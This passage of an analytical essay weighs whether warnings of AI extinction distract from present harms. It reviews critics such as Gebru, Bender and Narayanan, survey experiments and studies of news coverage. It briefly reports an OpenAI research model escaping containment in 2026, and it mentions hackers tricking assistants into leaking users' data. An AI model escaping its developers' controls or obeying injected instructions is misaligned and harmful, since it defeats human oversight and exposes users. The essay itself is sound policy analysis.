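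Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check whether an answer is right, which isn't possible for much human work. Even so, these results support the first step of the advocates' argument, that rapid improvement would continue, much more than they support the sceptics.

We learn much less from them about the second step, the loss of control. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways when it chose to. The people who checked Alpöge's proof worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. It is encouraging that they could trust a machine's result before anyone understood the ideas behind it. But the check depended on an exact statement of what the proof had to show, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for a powerful AI system to act safely in the world.

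OpenAI's failure to contain a research model in September 2026 is closer to what the advocates feared, although the company was able to stop and tighten its controls. An advocate can reasonably see the incident as an early warning, and a sceptic can reply that people noticed the problem and dealt with it. Neither can use it to estimate the probability of extinction without further assumptions about how much more capable AI will become, what it will try to do and whether people could still stop it.

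## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

We can ask how talk of extinction affects other problems without knowing how likely extinction is. Vincent came close to this question in April 2023, when he wrote that society was already struggling to deal with existing AI systems, and again in May, when he treated present harms as a point of agreement. The critics he left out went further. They thought that warnings about the end of humanity made existing harms harder to deal with and benefited AI companies.

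### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The title compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together by probability and, in the authors' view, doesn't understand them. Four of the paper's authors objected to the letter: the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led research on ethical AI at Google.

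DAIR published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, on 31 March 2023. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They listed three harms that were already happening:

- Companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale to make products that enriched a few firms.
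- Synthetic media were spreading, which reproduced oppression and endangered the supply of reliable information.
- Power was concentrating in a few hands, which made social inequality worse.

They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. They also thought that describing programs as minds encourages people to trust the output too readily and shifts responsibility away from the builders. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken.

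The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The institute had also asked for legal liability and independent audits, and it shared Gebru and colleagues' view that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. Gebru and colleagues were right that the letter ignored exploited workers and stolen data, but they overstated the point in writing that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it raised the issue of propaganda and proposed watermarks. The letter's favourable press also dismayed them.

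Mitchell raised a moral objection, telling Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, said that some very important risks fall short of extinction and don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

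### Narayanan's criticism

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor replied to the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the institute that three of the main risks concerned misinformation, work and safety, but thought it had chosen a speculative version of each.

The institute feared a flood of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that propaganda is harder to spread than to produce, and that careless use of AI was doing more damage. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that AI would make all jobs obsolete, and pointed to people who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. On safety, they worried less about losing control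 of civilisation than about hackers, who might trick an AI assistant into revealing its user's private data or shutting down a system.

They wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from such problems, though they gave no figures for the resources. They were more specific about how companies gained, arguing that fear of propaganda gave a company a reason to keep its models secret and that exaggerated accounts of AI's abilities made its products look more impressive. Instead of a pause, they suggested rules like those for product safety, which would differ between, say, a search engine and a medical tool.

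In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the long-term worries valid but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. That is a claim about motive, which is harder to prove than one about effects. On the day of the extinction statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it.

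### Bender on the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety hoped that a list of respected names would encourage others to speak up. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* includes a tweet in which Bender called the list "a wall of shame" to which people were adding their own names. Columbia Journalism Review quoted another, in which she accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and polluted information. "We should make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask," she wrote, referring to the cartoon in which the monster is usually a crook in costume.

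Bender made the argument at length with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay for Scientific American. Their examples included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing poor research that could "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also called AI companies' voluntary commitments to President Biden in the summer of 2023 "toothless".

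Their case rested partly on a low opinion of what language models can do, and that opinion has aged badly. They wrote that the models could not reason, and that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its systems solved problems absent from their training data. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is such a test for language models in general, because there was no earlier proof to copy. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in November 2026. Wrongful arrests are no less serious as a result, but it is harder to call every scenario with very capable AI imaginary. Bender's priorities had not changed by January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) described her as more concerned with immediate risks.

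### Three claims in one

Dylan Baker of DAIR told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted both the public and regulators. Together with the accusations about motive, that makes three claims:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Regulators and funders give present harms less time and money as a result.
- AI companies gain from the change, through investment, influence or weaker rules.

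Each of these claims could be true without the others. A minister might listen to worried executives while voters still cared about jobs and privacy, and a company might benefit from the publicity even if nobody forgot about biased software. Researchers have run experiments only on the claim about the public.

### The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

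One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading none. The adjusted P value is the probability that an effect at least that large would arise by chance, corrected upwards because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

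| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
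| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it repeated only the American half of the second. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

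This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes people forget more ordinary worries. But reading five headlines is a poor substitute for following months of news. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of warnings from Altman, Hinton and others, so the experiments can't show the effect of the first warnings. Participants could also rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes made a more careful claim than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

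Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that extinction is too weak a message to attract attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

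### What people feared and what they read

The Verge's parent company and a research consultancy polled more than 2,000 American adults about both kinds of danger in April 2023, after the pause letter and before the extinction statement. In the results, which The Verge published in late June as *Hope, fear, and AI*, 38 percent agreed that AI would wipe out human civilisation. More expected threats to privacy (68 percent), misuse by governments and companies (67 percent) and job losses (63 percent). Many respondents must have held several of these fears at once, but a single poll can't show whether one fear was displacing another. Only about a third of respondents had tried any of the AI tools listed in the poll.

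The introduction to the poll results comes closer to the distraction argument than anything Vincent wrote about the two warnings. It describes industry figures such as Altman as wanting the big AI companies to steer regulation, "shifting the focus to perceived future threats", and contrasts them with European politicians who were more concerned about current dangers. The credits name Edwin Wong and Sebastian Fernandez as the study's authors and do not list Vincent, so there is no good reason to attribute the sentence to him. The sentence also describes only what executives wanted, and the poll did not measure whether they got it.

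Extinction was a minor subject in news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries, and found 16,312 that reported some negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6 percent dealt with risks to society, such as economic disruption and political deception, and 32.9 percent with legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent. That share was a little higher in Europe (9 percent) and in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent).

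These figures count against the idea that the press wrote about little besides extinction, but they have limitations. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the articles, and it often chose different categories from human coders, although many of its "mistakes" were also plausible. Paywalls and missing pages kept out most of the articles they had identified. The "risks to society" category includes predictions, such as AI replacing workers, as well as present harms. An average over almost three years could also hide a few weeks around May 2023 when extinction crowded out everything else.

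The critics can also find some support in the figures. Environmental damage, one of the subjects of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, appeared in only 1.86 percent of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. But the figures don't show that coverage of existential risk reduced coverage of environmental damage.

### Cause and effect

News coverage and public opinion are weak evidence of what companies gained or what governments did. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered both in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, when they reconstructed the distraction argument in numbered premises. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so had a stake in the answer.

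A main source for their version was a 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its authors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine sets countries racing to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, the argument runs:

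1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

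The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was causing it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear, because its success attracted investors, and the faster development that followed alarmed people. This is their most convincing objection. The boom and the warnings happened at the same time, and the critics had mostly inferred from this that one contributed to the other.

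Swoboda and colleagues attributed executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. They compared AI with tobacco and energy, where companies influenced policy for years and usually played risks down. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, whereas a tobacco company had nothing to gain from calling cigarettes a threat to civilisation. They made a better point that many of the extinction statement's other signatories had no company to promote.

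There was limited evidence that companies kept turning the discussion to the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature, because a present harm was hurting its brand. Swoboda and colleagues also cited whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They took this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. It could equally mean that a company is happy to discuss dangers in general but much less happy when its own staff report specific ones.

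Politicians could hear about extinction and still act on present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These are only two American examples, so they don't show how often this happened.

The second premise also has a weakness, since attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. Rules that make companies test their current products may also help with more dangerous ones later. Swoboda and colleagues relied on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and present harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still getting money. But interest in almost everything about AI grew after ChatGPT's release, so the search figures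 can't rule out that interest in present harms would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

They also conceded that some distraction was possible. Someone worried about biased software may want companies to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think that a waste of effort. If a regulator can address only one of these concerns, the choice matters. They called the claims of distraction "largely unsupported", which puts the burden of proof on the critics but does not show that the critics are wrong.

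### Regulators and funders

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can't fill this gap because the people who decide government policy aren't representative of the public. A minister may hear about AI mainly from advisers and company executives. A foundation may have a handful of trustees, and if three of them become convinced that extinction is the most important problem, its grants can change completely without any change in opinion polls.

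*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how shared visions of AI's future affect what governments prioritize. It is based on a close reading of three manifesto-like texts, including one by people who fear an AI catastrophe and one by people who want to speed up AI. Such a reading can show what each group wants governments to do, but not whether any government listened.

The critics' best example may be the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that it emphasised existential risk, but argued that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, though in making it they also concede that governments put extinction first at a major meeting on AI. The agenda doesn't show whether any of those governments then did less about biased policing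 software or stolen data. Finding out would require comparing their budgets, staff and court cases before and after the warnings.
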